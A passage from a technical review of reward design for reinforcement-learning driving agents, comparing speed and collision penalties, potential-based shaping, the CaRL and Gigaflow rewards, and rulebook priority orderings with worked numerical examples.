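With a step penalty of $p = 0.3$, which was too weak on its own, and a slope of $k = 1.1$, driving at 70 km/h earns 0.66 per step, against 1 at the limit. If the car's speed varies around its target with a standard deviation of 1 km/h, the best target is 1.9 km/h below the limit, and the car exceeds the limit in about 3% of steps. The step penalty makes the car keep this margin, and the slope makes large violations unattractive. Neither term depends on rain or fog, so the car still drives at nearly 50 km/h in conditions where it should slow down.

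### Scaling the collision penalty with speed

If every collision subtracts the same amount, an agent that can no longer avoid one gains nothing by braking. With a progress reward, it gets a higher total reward by staying at full speed until the impact. Several rewards therefore increase the penalty with speed $v$, in m/s. The table compares the shapes of these penalties for a car that brakes from 15 to 5 m/s before an unavoidable crash.

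| Penalty | At 15 m/s | At 5 m/s | Reduction from braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed: 1 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| Tartu, at full weight: $1 + 0.1v$ | 2.5 | 1.5 | 40% |
| Think2Drive, as rebuilt by Jaeger and colleagues: $1 + v$ | 16 | 6 | 63% |
| LeTS-Drive, divided by 1,000: $v^2 + 0.5$ | 225.5 | 25.5 | 89% |

The squared-speed term matches the physics most closely, since kinetic energy grows with $v^2$. Without the constant term, however, a collision at 0.5 m/s would subtract only 0.25 from the reward, and an agent might push through a queue of vehicles to save time.

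Sisask and colleagues base the collision penalty on the speed of the agent's own vehicle, so a car that pulls out in front of fast traffic and stops there receives the smallest possible penalty when another vehicle hits it. The speed difference between the two vehicles would be a better measure, but it would also penalise a car that was waiting correctly when another driver ran into it. To avoid penalising that car, a designer needs a rule for assigning fault, which requires another detector.

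### Adding distance to time-to-collision

A TTC penalty misses close following at equal speed, and a headway penalty misses a stationary queue far ahead. The obvious repair is to use both:

$$r = -\max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{\text{TTC}}{4}\right) - \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{\text{headway}}{1.8}\right)$$

This covers both cases but also penalises the agent when another car cuts in and pulls away. Switching the headway term off whenever the gap is growing would remove that penalty, but it adds a cutoff at zero closing speed. A car 5 m behind its leader could then fall back at 0.1 m/s without penalty, close the gap again and repeat.

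A single term can handle all these cases if it compares the gap $d$ with the gap the car would need in an emergency. If both vehicles can brake at 6 m/s² and the follower reacts after one second, that gap is

$$d_{\text{need}} = v + \frac{v^2 - v_{\text{lead}}^2}{12}, \qquad r = -\max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{d}{d_{\text{need}}}\right)$$

In this formula, speeds are in m/s and distances in metres. If $d_{\text{need}}$ is zero or negative, the penalty is zero. The table applies the terms to the four scenes used earlier to compare TTC with headway.

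| Scene | TTC term | Headway term | Needed-gap term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m behind a car, both at 30 m/s | 0 | −0.91 | −0.83 |
| Constant-TTC approach, 4.1 m from the leader | −0.25 | −0.89 | −0.84 |
| Faster car has just cut in, 10 m ahead | 0 | −0.72 | 0 |
| Stationary queue 75 m ahead, agent at 30 m/s | −0.38 | 0 | −0.29 |

The needed-gap term also has a cutoff, and a well-trained agent will follow at exactly $d_{\text{need}}$ if the weight is large enough. At 30 m/s that gap is 30 m, which is enough only if the assumed reaction time and braking performance are correct, so a designer has to take both from the real vehicle. The term also doesn't cover a cyclist beside the car.

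### Bonuses that the agent can collect only once

An agent can repeat any event that earns a bonus. Suppose stopping at a red light earns 5, and the car can roll forward and stop again every two seconds. With ten steps per second and a discount factor of 0.99 per step, repeating this forever earns a discounted total of about 27. Limiting the bonus to once per light reduces that total to 5.

In *Learning to Drive from a World on Rails* (2021), Chen, Koltun and Krähenbühl gave their CARLA agent a bonus for braking in zones where it should stand still, such as at a red light. They did not let the bonus accumulate, so that the agent would not seek out these zones.

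"Once" needs a precise definition. If the bonus becomes available again when the car leaves the zone, the car can leave and return to collect it repeatedly. Even if the bonus is limited to one per light per drive, arriving at red earns 5 and arriving at green earns nothing, so the agent has a reason to slow down and wait for red. Replacing the bonus with a penalty for running a red light removes that reason, because arriving at green then scores no worse than stopping at red.

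The state should also record which bonuses the agent has already collected. Otherwise, the critic assigns the same value to situations that look identical but have different future returns.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that cannot create such loops. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which is high where the car seems well placed. Each move from $s$ to $s'$ then adds

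$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward. As an example with two states, let a car be either off-centre, with potential 0, or centred in its lane, with potential 1. The discount factor is 0.99.

| Move | Ordinary bonus for returning to the centre | Potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| Off-centre to centred | 1 | $0.99 \times 1 - 0 = 0.99$ |
| Centred to off-centre | 0 | $0.99 \times 0 - 1 = -1$ |
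| Staying centred | 0 | $0.99 \times 1 - 1 = -0.01$ |
| Staying off-centre | 0 | 0 |

With the ordinary bonus, an agent that swerves out and back forever earns about 50. With the potential, one such cycle earns $0.99 + 0.99 \times (-1) = 0$. Returning to the centre and staying there also earns 0 in total, because the small deductions for staying eventually cancel the 0.99.

The same cancellation happens with any number of states. Over $n$ steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

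$$\gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The first part vanishes if the drive continues forever and the potential stays within fixed bounds, or if the drive ends in a state with potential 0. The remaining part depends only on the starting state, so shaping changes the return of every policy from that state by the same amount and does not change which policy is best.

For the same reason, potential-based shaping cannot repair a cutoff in the true objective. In the earlier tests, closing in on a car with TTC held at 3 s earned 226, while following 30 m behind earned 200. If the starting state has a potential of 40, shaping lowers the two returns to 186 and 160, so the dangerous approach still earns 26 more.

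The guarantee also covers only the best policy, not what an agent learns in a limited time. A poorly chosen potential can slow learning, and an agent can still get stuck at a standstill.

The guarantee can fail if the code mishandles the end of a drive. Suppose the potential is the percentage of the route completed, without discounting. A car that crashes halfway has collected 50 points in shaping rewards, and the final step must subtract them. If the code omits that subtraction, the car keeps the 50 points despite the crash.

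### CaRL: route completion as the only income

In CaRL, a crashed car keeps its points deliberately, because route completion is the objective itself. Jaeger and colleagues replaced the usual weighted sum with

$$r_t = RC_t \prod_i p_{i,t} - T$$

$RC_t$ is the percentage of the route that the car completes in step $t$. Each soft penalty factor $p_{i,t}$ is 1 when the car complies with a rule and lower when it does not. Serious violations end the episode, with a terminal penalty $T$ of 1 for a collision or a red-light violation and 0 for other serious violations.

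A drive can therefore earn at most 100 points, however long it lasts. Standing still earns nothing, which removes the Roach reward's incentive to wait for red lights. The formula also contains no desired speed or position from a rule-based driver. Roach's agents had to follow lanes chosen by a route planner that ignored traffic. They had to change lanes at fixed points and sometimes stopped on a highway or hit another car there.

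With the rule removed, the agent still followed the planned lane most of the time because its input image showed the route. It began to choose lanes for itself only after Jaeger and colleagues stopped drawing the route outside intersections.

The reward fails the ranking test of Knox and colleagues because a crash halfway earns 49, more than the 0 for a parked car, though less than the 100 for an arrival. On a 1 km route, a beginner matches a parked car if it covers 10 m before crashing. That helps it start learning, but the undiscounted return also favours driving at almost any crash risk. For the return to favour driving only when collisions are rarer than one per 2,000 km, the terminal penalty would have to be about 200,000 instead of 1. When the road is blocked, the reward ranks waiting above crashing, as it should, because waiting subtracts nothing and crashing subtracts 1.

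#### How much of the result comes from the reward

The final agent reached a driving score of 64 on a CARLA benchmark with 36 routes. Roach scored 22, and Think2Drive, which learns partly inside its own model of the simulator, scored 7. Several things besides the reward changed between Roach and the final agent. Each row of the table adds a change to the row above.

| Change | Training samples | Mini-batch | Driving score |
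|---|---|---|---|
| Roach with its original settings | 10 million | 256 | 22 |
| Learning settings borrowed from Atari games | 10 million | 256 | 34 |
| New reward | 10 million | 256 | 21 |
| Larger mini-batch | 10 million | 1,024 | 38 |
| Small changes to training and network | 10 million | 1,024 | 41 |
| Wider view, route drawn only in intersections | 10 million | 1,024 | 31 |
| More data | 300 million | 16,384 | 64 |

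At 10 million samples, agents trained with the new reward score 38, only slightly better than the 34 achieved with the Roach reward and a small mini-batch, and individual training runs vary by more than that difference. The clearer advantage is that the new reward works with large mini-batches, which let many simulators collect data in parallel. The Roach reward failed with large mini-batches. Nobody has trained an agent with the Roach reward on 300 million samples, so the table does not show how much of the final 64 is due to the new reward and how much to the additional data.

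Think2Drive's result of 7 is weak evidence about its reward. Its code is not public, so Jaeger and colleagues rebuilt it and had to guess several settings. Their version trained for about 2 million steps.

#### The cutoffs that remain

CaRL has a simpler formula than most driving rewards, but its factors and endings still contain many thresholds. These are the values for CARLA:

| Rule | Cutoff | Effect |
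|---|---|---|
| Collision | Any contact | Episode ends, −1 |
| Red light | Entering the intersection on red | Episode ends, −1 |
| Stop sign | Crossing without first slowing to 0 m/s | Episode ends |
| Road edge | Leaving the drivable area | Episode ends |
| Route | More than 30 m away | Episode ends |
| Standstill | 90 s without exceeding 0.1 m/s | Episode ends |
| Pavement or oncoming lane | Entering it | Factor 0 |
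| Lane position, outside intersections | Lane centre to marking | Factor falls from 1 to 0 |
| Speeding | 0 to 8 km/h over the limit | Factor falls from 1 to 0 |
| TTC | Predicted collision within 1 s | Factor 0.5 for 500 steps |
| Comfort | Six limits on acceleration, jerk and turning | Factor falls by 1/12 per violated limit, for 500 steps |

Multiplying the reward by a speed term removes the need to choose a weight for the speed penalty. At 51 km/h in a 50 zone, the car covers 2% more ground per step but keeps only 7/8 of the reward, so it loses 11%. At 58 km/h or more it earns nothing, whatever its top speed. The best steady speed is exactly the limit, but an agent whose speed varies by 1 km/h does best by exceeding the limit in about 16% of steps, so a designer who needs stricter compliance still has to add a margin.

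The TTC factor penalizes a first violation heavily but adds little for another one soon after. Early in a 1 km route, a car driving at 10 m/s earns 0.1 per step and can expect a discounted return of about 10. A TTC violation halves its reward for the next 50 seconds, which removes about 5 points. A second violation ten seconds later extends the penalty by at most ten seconds, which subtracts less than 0.1 from the discounted return at that point. By the formula, an agent that has already come too close has little reason to avoid doing so again, short of a collision. Comparing violation rates with and without an active penalty would show whether trained agents behave this way.

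Other gaps follow from the table. A one-second forecast that assumes constant speed doesn't detect tailgating when both cars are travelling at the same speed. The collision penalty is the same at 2 and 20 m/s. The comfort limit for braking in CARLA is 20 m/s², about twice the deceleration ordinary tyres allow on a dry road. Jaeger and colleagues chose wide comfort limits so that the agent could stay within them, and they warn that the result might be uncomfortable in a real car.

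#### The survival bonus in nuPlan

The survival bonus described earlier, which gives nuPlan agents something to lose after they finish the route, turns the reward into a weighted average of progress and survival:

$$r_t^* = (1-s)\,r_t + \frac{100\,s}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of steps in a drive, and Jaeger and colleagues set $s$ to 0.6. The agent scored 91.3 out of 100 when the other cars replayed recorded driving and 90.6 when they reacted to the agent. PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, scored 92.8 and 92.1, respectively.

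Jaeger and colleagues modelled their weighted sum on the benchmark's own score, and training with it on twice the data produced scores of 93.9 and 93.1. So a weighted sum can work well if it matches the final metric and the car is already at speed when each drive starts.

High scores on this benchmark are not strong evidence for any reward, though, because lane following with a collision check is nearly enough to solve it (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*).

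### Penalty factors that never reach zero

A factor of 0 gives an agent no help in getting out of trouble. If a beginner can't yet avoid a violation, every action earns nothing. Jaeger and colleagues therefore keep the factors for such violations, including comfort, above zero. Selim and colleagues apply the idea to the whole reward:

$$r_h = p_h \prod_k f_{k,h} - c_h^{\text{area}} - c_h^{\text{ttc}}$$

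Here $p_h$ is progress relative to the speed limit, capped at the limit and never negative. Six factors $f_{k,h}$ cover the drivable area, lane position, direction, speed, TTC and comfort. The comfort factor never falls below 0.5, and the others never below 0.1. The last two terms subtract extra penalties close to the hard limits. A plan that breaks a hard limit scores −5 in total.

With one factor at 0.1, forward progress still earns a tenth of its usual reward, so the agent can tell useful movement from useless movement. But the agent can still earn something while continuing the violation. The floor also helps only with a single fault, because two factors at 0.1 leave 1% of the reward and three leave 0.1%, which is hardly different from zero.

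The size of the −5 needs the same check as any other terminal penalty. If driving at the speed limit earns 1 per step, a perfect plan is worth 27.5 after discounting, and standing still is worth 0. By the formula, driving scores higher than standing still as long as fewer than 85% of plans end in a collision. Selim and colleagues do not rely on the reward alone, because their agent learns from recorded human driving and their method penalises plans that depart from it.

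Their nuPlan results give little evidence about the reward itself. Pure imitation scored 89.8 with replayed traffic and 82.4 with reactive traffic. Reinforcement learning with this reward scored 89.4 and 83.4, differences smaller than the variation between checkpoints. Adding their constraint on interactions with other cars raised the scores to 91.3 and 84.3. They did not test another reward in its place.

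### Gigaflow: many terms with random weights

Gigaflow takes the opposite approach to CaRL. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues kept a sum of nine groups of terms, covering goals, collisions, the road edge, comfort, lane keeping, speed, reversing, red lights and elapsed time. Instead of searching for the right weights, they drew new ones for each agent in each episode:

$$R = \sum_j c_j R_j, \qquad c_j \text{ random}$$

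The network receives its reward weights as an input, so it learns a different way of driving for each combination. After training, an engineer can choose a driving style by setting the weights, without retraining. During training, cautious cars share the road with cars that ignore red lights, and no agent can see the others' weights. Up to 5% of agents occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake suddenly for no reason.

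Gigaflow turns off its penalty for elapsed time while the car is stationary. This makes agents more willing to wait at lights and intersections, and reduces their incentive to crash early instead of waiting.

There is good evidence that the weights change behaviour as intended. In the Tartu replication, Sisask and colleagues found that 49% of collisions involved at least one car with a collision weight below 0.1, although only about a fifth of all pairs of cars include one. Pairs in which both cars had weights that low made up 1% of all pairs but 8% of collisions.

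#### Results and costs

Without training on any of the benchmarks' data, Gigaflow scored between 92 and 99 on three sets of CARLA routes and 93.8 in nuPlan with reactive traffic. CaRL's CARLA score of 64 comes from a harder version of the benchmark with much faster traffic, so it is not comparable with Gigaflow's.

In its own simulator, the agent drove more than 3 million km between incidents, but only in traffic made up of copies of itself. For that test, the team gave every car weights that put safety first and reduced the random disturbances. In CARLA, the same system collided with another vehicle about once every 14 km on one set of routes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues attribute most of its benchmark violations to faults in the benchmarks, such as pedestrians who run into the road without reacting to the car.

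Training covered 1.6 billion km and about a trillion agent steps in less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. At the stated price of under $5 per million km, the run cost less than $8,000. CaRL's CARLA training took a week on a similar machine.

Jaeger and colleagues object that random weights require the network to learn many policies, and that someone still has to tune the weights afterwards. They note that their agent, CaRL, scored 93.1 in nuPlan with a thousandth of Gigaflow's samples. That comparison favours CaRL, because this version of it trained on nuPlan scenes with the benchmark's own weights, while Gigaflow used neither in training. Both took similar total computing effort, since Gigaflow's simulator is much faster.

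#### What random weights leave in place

Randomising a weight does not change where its cutoff lies or what its detector measures. The Tartu agents trained with random weights still drove around the end of a stop line, even with every penalty at its maximum, because a penalty for crossing the line does not apply to a car that never touches it. CaRL's rule about entering the intersection on red addresses this problem directly. CaRL's factor of 0 for the oncoming lane would not be enough, since a car waiting at the light also earns nothing.

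The method also doesn't guarantee good driving. The Tartu agents used a reward closely based on Gigaflow's and scored between 17 and 30 on the same CARLA routes, though the two systems differ in much more than their rewards.

Varied traffic may matter as much as varied weights. Distelzweig and colleagues trained an agent in self-play with a fixed reward for reaching the goal, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. In difficult scenes, it scored 59.5 among copies of itself and 46.7 among cars that followed the Intelligent Driver Model. The researchers conclude that such agents overfit to their training partners. Those two scores alone are weaker evidence than they seem, because the self-play traffic was apparently easier to drive in. A rule-based planner that had never trained with either kind of traffic also dropped, from 29.1 to 24.0.

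Some behaviour is hard to express as a reward term. Sisask and colleagues have not found a general rule for deciding whether a car yielded at a stop line, and they suggest combining self-play with human driving data. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) combines the two, with a reward that gives only 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. The designer then doesn't have to write a cutoff for every habit of good driving, but the agent may also learn unwanted habits from the recordings.

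### Choosing a repair by symptom

The table starts from what an engineer sees in a trained agent. The last column lists the side effect to test for after the change.

| Symptom | Likely cause | First repair to try | What to check afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed often drifts just over the limit | Hinge penalty with unsteady control | Add a small step, or start the penalty 1 to 2 km/h earlier | Share of steps above the legal limit |
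| Car drives at top speed and accepts the penalty | Step penalty too small | Add a slope steeper than the progress reward, or multiply progress by a factor | Speeds on an empty road |
| Car follows closely with no TTC violations | No term for distance | Needed-gap term, or TTC plus headway | Braking after harmless cut-ins |
| Car does not brake before an unavoidable crash | Fixed collision penalty | Penalty that grows with impact speed, plus a constant | Pushing other cars at low speed |
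| Car circles or repeats a manoeuvre | Repeatable bonus | One bonus per drive, or potential-based shaping | Waiting for a chance to collect the bonus |
| Car never sets off | Reward for standing still, or a large terminal penalty | Reward only route progress and start with a small terminal penalty | Crash rate, and the ranking of a halfway crash |
| Car crashes instead of waiting | Penalty for elapsed time | Switch the time penalty off at standstill | Stalling on a clear road |
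| Car gets careless near the end of a drive | No reward left to lose | Survival bonus | Return of a parked car |
| Car violates a rule more often after the first time | One long penalty that barely grows with repeated violations | Make each new violation count | Learning speed early in training |
| Car avoids a line but breaks the rule behind it | Detector measures the wrong event | Change the detector, not the weight | Manoeuvres that the new detector misses |
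| Small changes in weights change the driving style | No single set of weights suits every situation | Random weights as an input to the network | Exploits that persist at every weight |
| Enough progress always outweighs a serious violation | The sum lets one aim compensate for another | A priority ordering of rules | Rules that block all progress |

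## Priority orderings in place of weighted sums

In a weighted sum, enough progress can outweigh any violation. A priority ordering prevents this by comparing two drives on the most important rule first and using the next rule only to break a tie. The designer has to decide which rule matters more, but not by how much. However, under a strict ordering a car may wait forever behind a parked van, and the rules still contain cutoffs.

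### What a rulebook is

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) presents the rulebook, which was developed for nuTonomy's self-driving cars. Each rule is a function that gives every possible drive a violation score of zero or more, where zero means full compliance. No drive counts as forbidden, so the car can still rank its options when all of them are bad and pick the least harmful one.

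The form of a rule's score matters as much as the shape of a penalty in a reward. Censi and colleagues give three versions of a 45 km/h speed limit. The first scores 1 if the car ever exceeds the limit and 0 otherwise. The second counts the seconds above the limit, and the third multiplies those seconds by the highest excess. The first version is a step, so once the car has to exceed 45 km/h, perhaps to avoid a crash, only lower-priority rules limit its speed.

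A rulebook is a set of rules with a pre-order, which is a priority relation that need not cover every pair. Two rules are comparable if one has higher priority, equivalent if they have the same priority, and incomparable if the designer has left the question open. Drive $x$ is at least as good as drive $y$ if, for every rule $r$ that $x$ violates more,

$$r(x) > r(y) \ \Rightarrow\ r'(x) < r'(y) \ \text{ for some rule } r' \text{ of higher priority than } r$$

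A priority ordering is lexicographic if every rule has its own rank. If two rules are equivalent or incomparable, doing better on one can't make up for doing worse on the other. Two drives that each do better on one of these rules stay unranked unless a higher-priority rule separates them.

### A parked van, ranked by weights and by priority

A van blocks part of a lane and leaves 2.2 m free up to the centreline. The car is 1.8 m wide and should keep 1 m away from parked vehicles. It can squeeze past inside its lane, cross the centreline while the oncoming lane is empty, or wait. The table gives the violation scores after 30 seconds on a 200 m route. None of the options involves a collision.

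| Option | Clearance short of 1 m | Car over the centreline | Route not yet driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squeeze past | 0.6 m | 0 | 60 m |
| Cross the centreline | 0 | 0.6 m | 20 m |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 180 m |

A weighted sum can rank any of the three first, depending on the weights. The weights below are penalties per metre for clearance, centreline and undriven route, in that order.

| Weights | Squeeze | Cross | Wait | Lowest penalty |
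|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100, 1 | 120 | 80 | 180 | Cross |
| 100, 200, 1 | 120 | 140 | 180 | Squeeze |
| 100, 100, 0.2 | 72 | 64 | 36 | Wait |

Few designers could predict from the weights alone that the last row makes the car wait. With a rulebook, they can read the result off the order. Avoiding collisions comes first in each of these:

| Order after collisions | Best option |
|---|---|
| Clearance, lane keeping, progress | Wait |
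| Lane keeping, clearance, progress | Wait |
| Clearance, progress, lane keeping | Cross |
| Lane keeping, progress, clearance | Squeeze |
| Progress, then the others | Cross |

Now suppose oncoming traffic fills the other lane and the van leaves too little room, so the car can get past only by scraping it. With a weight of 1 per undriven metre and a total penalty of 500 for the scrape, hitting the van is better than waiting if waiting leaves more than 500 m undriven. Under the rulebook, waiting is better no matter how much distance it leaves undriven.

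The same strictness makes the car wait when it shouldn't. If lane keeping and clearance both outrank progress, the car never passes the van, even on an empty road. If the van leaves less than 1.8 m of room, ranking lane keeping above progress is enough to hold the car there forever. Terminal penalties can also make an agent stand still, but a smaller penalty or a safer driver changes that. Better driving doesn't help here, because the ordering ranks waiting above passing even for a perfect driver.

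Censi and colleagues avoid this in a similar example by placing a rule against ending up blocked above lane keeping and clearance, so waiting ranks last. The rule needs a good blockage detector. If the detector also counts a queue at a red light as a blockage, the car will cross the centreline to pass the queue.

### Refining a rulebook

With the blockage rule on top and the other two incomparable, squeezing and crossing stay unranked. Censi and colleagues consider this useful, since a general rulebook can leave details to a country or manufacturer. They allow three changes, and prove that none of them reverses a ranking the rulebook already gives:

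- Priority refinement ranks two rules whose order was open. Putting clearance above lane keeping makes the car cross the centreline, and the opposite order makes it squeeze past.
- Rule aggregation merges equivalent rules into one, for example by adding their scores with positive weights.
- Rule augmentation adds a new rule below all existing ones. A rule added higher up could overturn earlier rankings.

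Merging several rules into one reintroduces weights. In one planning experiment, a stationary vehicle prevents the car from changing lanes at a suitable distance before a junction. The merged rule adds two penalties, one for changing lanes too close to the junction and one for turning sharply, with the second multiplied by a constant. The value of that constant determines the path.

In another experiment, a single priority determines which vehicle the car hits. The car is travelling at 9.5 m/s when two vehicles appear about 12 m ahead, one in each lane, and move towards it at 1 m/s. Its braking limit of 3.5 m/s² gives a stopping distance of 12.9 m, so it cannot avoid a collision. If all collisions count equally, the car swerves into the opposite lane, where it has more distance to brake and hits the vehicle at a lower speed. If avoiding collisions that are its own fault takes priority, it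 stays in its lane and hits the vehicle driving against the direction of traffic at a higher speed. Censi and colleagues think public debate and regulation, not engineers, should settle priorities of this kind.

### When the top rule never ties

In a priority ordering, lower rules count only when the options tie on the higher ones. Suppose the top rule scores the estimated probability of a collision, which is 0.002% for crossing the centreline and 0.001% for waiting. The agent waits because of a difference of one in 100,000, however long the delay. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025), a theoretical study of lexicographic objectives, states the assumption that even the smallest gain on the first priority outweighs a large gain on the second.

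Unsteady control has the same effect. Suppose the 50 km/h limit outranks progress, and the car's speed varies around its target with a standard deviation of 1 km/h. The car exceeds the limit in 2.3% of steps with a target of 48 km/h, 0.13% at 47 and 0.003% at 46. Every reduction improves the expected score on the top rule, so the best target speed is zero. Under a weighted sum with a step penalty of 0.5, the same car aimed about 2.1 km/h below the limit.

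Ties come back if the score is exactly zero over a range. A clearance rule that scores $\max(0,\ 1 - \text{gap})$ gives zero at both 1 m and 3 m, so the next rule can choose between them. The cutoff also puts the optimum at the boundary. If the next priority is a shorter path, the car passes the van at exactly 1 m.

Abouelazm and colleagues describe rulebooks as a "threshold-free ordering approach", in contrast to a learning method that needs a hand-tuned threshold for each objective. The phrase is correct for the ranking step, because Censi and colleagues compare scores without any tolerance, but the rules themselves can contain thresholds. Even the four-rule example with the blocked lane includes a minimum clearance, which its designers suggest learning from data. An engineer who adopts a rulebook still has to list and test the cutoffs, and the optimum still lies at the boundary they set.

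### Planning by relaxing rules

A rulebook only ranks drives. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) presents a planner that generates them. It sorts rules into classes of equal priority and strictly orders the classes, so any two rules can be compared. The planner first looks for a drive that obeys every rule. If it finds none, it relaxes the lowest class, then other sets of classes in increasing order of the highest priority each contains, and stops at the first set that allows a drive.

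The test used eight rules. Clearance from pedestrians ranks highest and minimum speed ranks lowest. Lane keeping and comfort are together just above minimum speed. The required clearances grow with the car's speed, so the car can often satisfy them by slowing down. Each score runs from 0 to 1. In the table, the drive on the left ranks above the one on the right.

| Simulated scene | Ranked higher | Ranked lower |
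|---|---|---|
| Two parked vehicles and two pedestrians | Minimum speed 0.646 | Lane keeping 0.124, minimum speed 0.111 |
| Parked vehicle, pedestrian getting out | Car stops behind the vehicle and breaks only the minimum-speed rule | Lane keeping 0.058, minimum speed 0.359 |
| The same scene, compared with a path drawn by hand | Lane keeping 0.028, minimum speed 0.742 | Lane keeping 0.025, clearance from moving vehicles 0.01 |

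The second row shows the parked-van problem in a working planner. Stopping behind the vehicle was correct under the ordering, but Xiao and colleagues remark that it may not be desirable. They then overrode the ordering by relaxing lane keeping and comfort as well, and the car drove round the vehicle. This was sensible behaviour, but by their own definition it was worse than stopping.

In the third row, a clearance violation of 0.01 outweighs a minimum-speed violation of 0.742, a score that means the car drove far below the minimum speed for much of the scene. Xiao and colleagues use such comparisons as a pass/fail test: a drive fails if the planner finds any better one. They expect this to reject too many drives over tiny differences, and suggest a "provisional pass" for close cases. Deciding which cases count as close would require another threshold.

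When the planner relaxes several rules at once, it still minimises a weighted sum of their squared violations, with larger weights for higher classes. Within a class, it compares drives by their largest violation score, so a drive that scores 0.35 on both lane keeping and comfort ranks above a drive that scores 0.4 on one and 0 on the other. That ranking depends on how the designer scaled metres of lane violation and units of acceleration to the same range.

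The search can be slow because $N$ classes give $2^N$ sets to try in the worst case. Censi and colleagues had about 15 rules in their production software, but they estimated that full coverage of the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules in a dozen priority groups, which gives 4,096 sets. Xiao and colleagues usually needed less than 0.01 s for each optimisation step. At that rate, a ten-second drive with 0.1 s steps would take up to a second per set, and trying every set could take over an hour, though most searches would stop much earlier.

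This first planner is also given everyone else's movements in advance. In *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021) added a version for a car with limited sensor range, which plans a short way ahead and considers only the rules for road users it has detected. They ignore exact ties between two drives' scores, which they consider very unlikely. This is reasonable for violated rules, but ties at zero are common, and without them the minimum-speed rule would never have mattered.

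### Agreement with human judgement

The priorities may be wrong even if the planner follows them perfectly. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) tested a rulebook against human preferences. It formalised 19 rules and sorted them into seven groups, so that a designer can reorder whole groups. The default order puts avoiding collisions and staying on the correct part of the road first, then clearances, predictable driving and early precautions, and lastly progress and comfort.

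The human judgements come from Reasonable Crowd, a dataset that Helou and colleagues published in 2021. It has 92 traffic scenes, each with several possible drives. People compared the drives in pairs, and a statistical model combined their votes into one preference per pair.

| Method | Pairs ranked as people did |
|---|---|
| Earlier rulebook with a decision tree | 78.4% |
| Logistic regression | 79.1% |
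| *ScenicRules* rulebook | 80.9% |
| *ScenicRules* rulebook with tuned cutoffs | 81.8% |
| Random forest | 82.3% |

The results vary by about two points between test splits, so the differences are small. Individual people agreed with the combined preference only about 84% of the time, which leaves little room for improvement. Still, a rulebook not fitted to these judgements did about as well as two statistical models trained on them, which is good evidence for the upper part of the ordering.

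Chang and colleagues left progress and comfort out of the test because of limitations in the dataset, so it does not evaluate the lower part of the ordering. They argue that including them would do no harm, as both rank lowest. But in the parked van example, people must choose between progress and lane keeping, and the test cannot show whether they would agree that lane keeping should take priority.

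#### Cutoffs and detectors in the 19 rules

Nine of the 19 rules contain a total of 12 numerical cutoffs, including two TTC limits, five minimum distances and the speed limit. The rule for acknowledging pedestrians and cyclists has four, covering time, speed, distance and acceleration. Chang and colleagues tuned the cutoffs from the highest-ranked rule down, because a change near the top affects the most comparisons. Tuning gained about one point, which is within the variation between splits.

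They also changed what some rules measure:

| Change | Agreement | Changed preferences | Changed deciding rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rules | 81.0% | – | – |
| Add up clearance violations instead of taking the largest | 80.9% | 6 | 1 |
| Sort vehicles into front, left and right by the car's heading instead of its path | 81.6% | 23 | 251 |
| Check the car's centre instead of its outline for the correct side of the road | 79.0% | 69 | 171 |

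The last change is the choice of detector, which also arises for lane edges and stop lines, and it changed agreement more than tuning the cutoffs did. In the heading test, overall agreement hardly changed, but a different rule decided the preference in 251 cases, which an evaluator who checks only the final ranking would miss.

#### One order for every scene

Chang and colleagues then chose a separate group order for each scene, always keeping collisions first, and agreement rose to 86%. That is the best any reordering could achieve on the same judgements, so it overstates how well such orders would do on new scenes. People might want different orders because of cases like one in which several pedestrians came close to the car. The default rulebook ranked an evasive lane change above keeping course because it put clearance above predictable driving. Most people wanted the car to keep its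 course, since the pedestrians had caused the problem.

#### Scoring agents with the rulebook

To test driving agents, Chang and colleagues give each rule the weight $2^m$, where $m$ is the number of rules below it, and add up the weights of all violated rules. In a strict order of four rules, the weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1. Breaking only the top rule scores 8, which is worse than the 7 for breaking the other three together. The score ignores the size of each violation, so a clearance shortfall of 1 cm counts as much as one of 1 m.

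They tested a rule-based planner and a PPO-trained agent on 200 common scenes and 27 near-accidents they had reconstructed from Californian collision reports. Each scene had 30 variations, and a search program picked variations likely to cause violations. The scores below run from 0 (no violations) to 1 (every rule broken).

| Scenes | Planner, average score | PPO agent, average score |
|---|---|---|
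| Common, vehicles only | 0.127 | 0.134 |
| Common, with pedestrians or cyclists | 0.124 | 0.161 |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | 0.470 | 0.252 |
| Near-accident, with pedestrians or cyclists | 0.265 | 0.105 |

The planner scored better in common scenes and the PPO agent in near-accidents. Between 77% and 99% of the drives broke at least one rule, including minor violations.

An average of these scores across drives no longer follows the priority order. With weights of 8 and 1, a driver who breaks the top rule in one drive out of eight has the same average as a driver who breaks the bottom rule in every drive. To keep the order, an evaluator has to compare violation rates for the top rule first, which brings back the problem of ties.

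### Large weights as a substitute

The easiest way to train an agent on a priority ordering is to keep the weighted sum and space the weights far apart. For rules that a drive either obeys or breaks, it is enough to use powers of two as the weights.

Continuous scores need much larger weights. Suppose one drive is better on the upper rule by $d$ but worse on the lower rule by up to $M$. With a weight of 1 on the lower rule, the sum agrees with the ordering only if the upper weight $W$ satisfies

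$$W d > M \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad W > \frac{M}{d}$$

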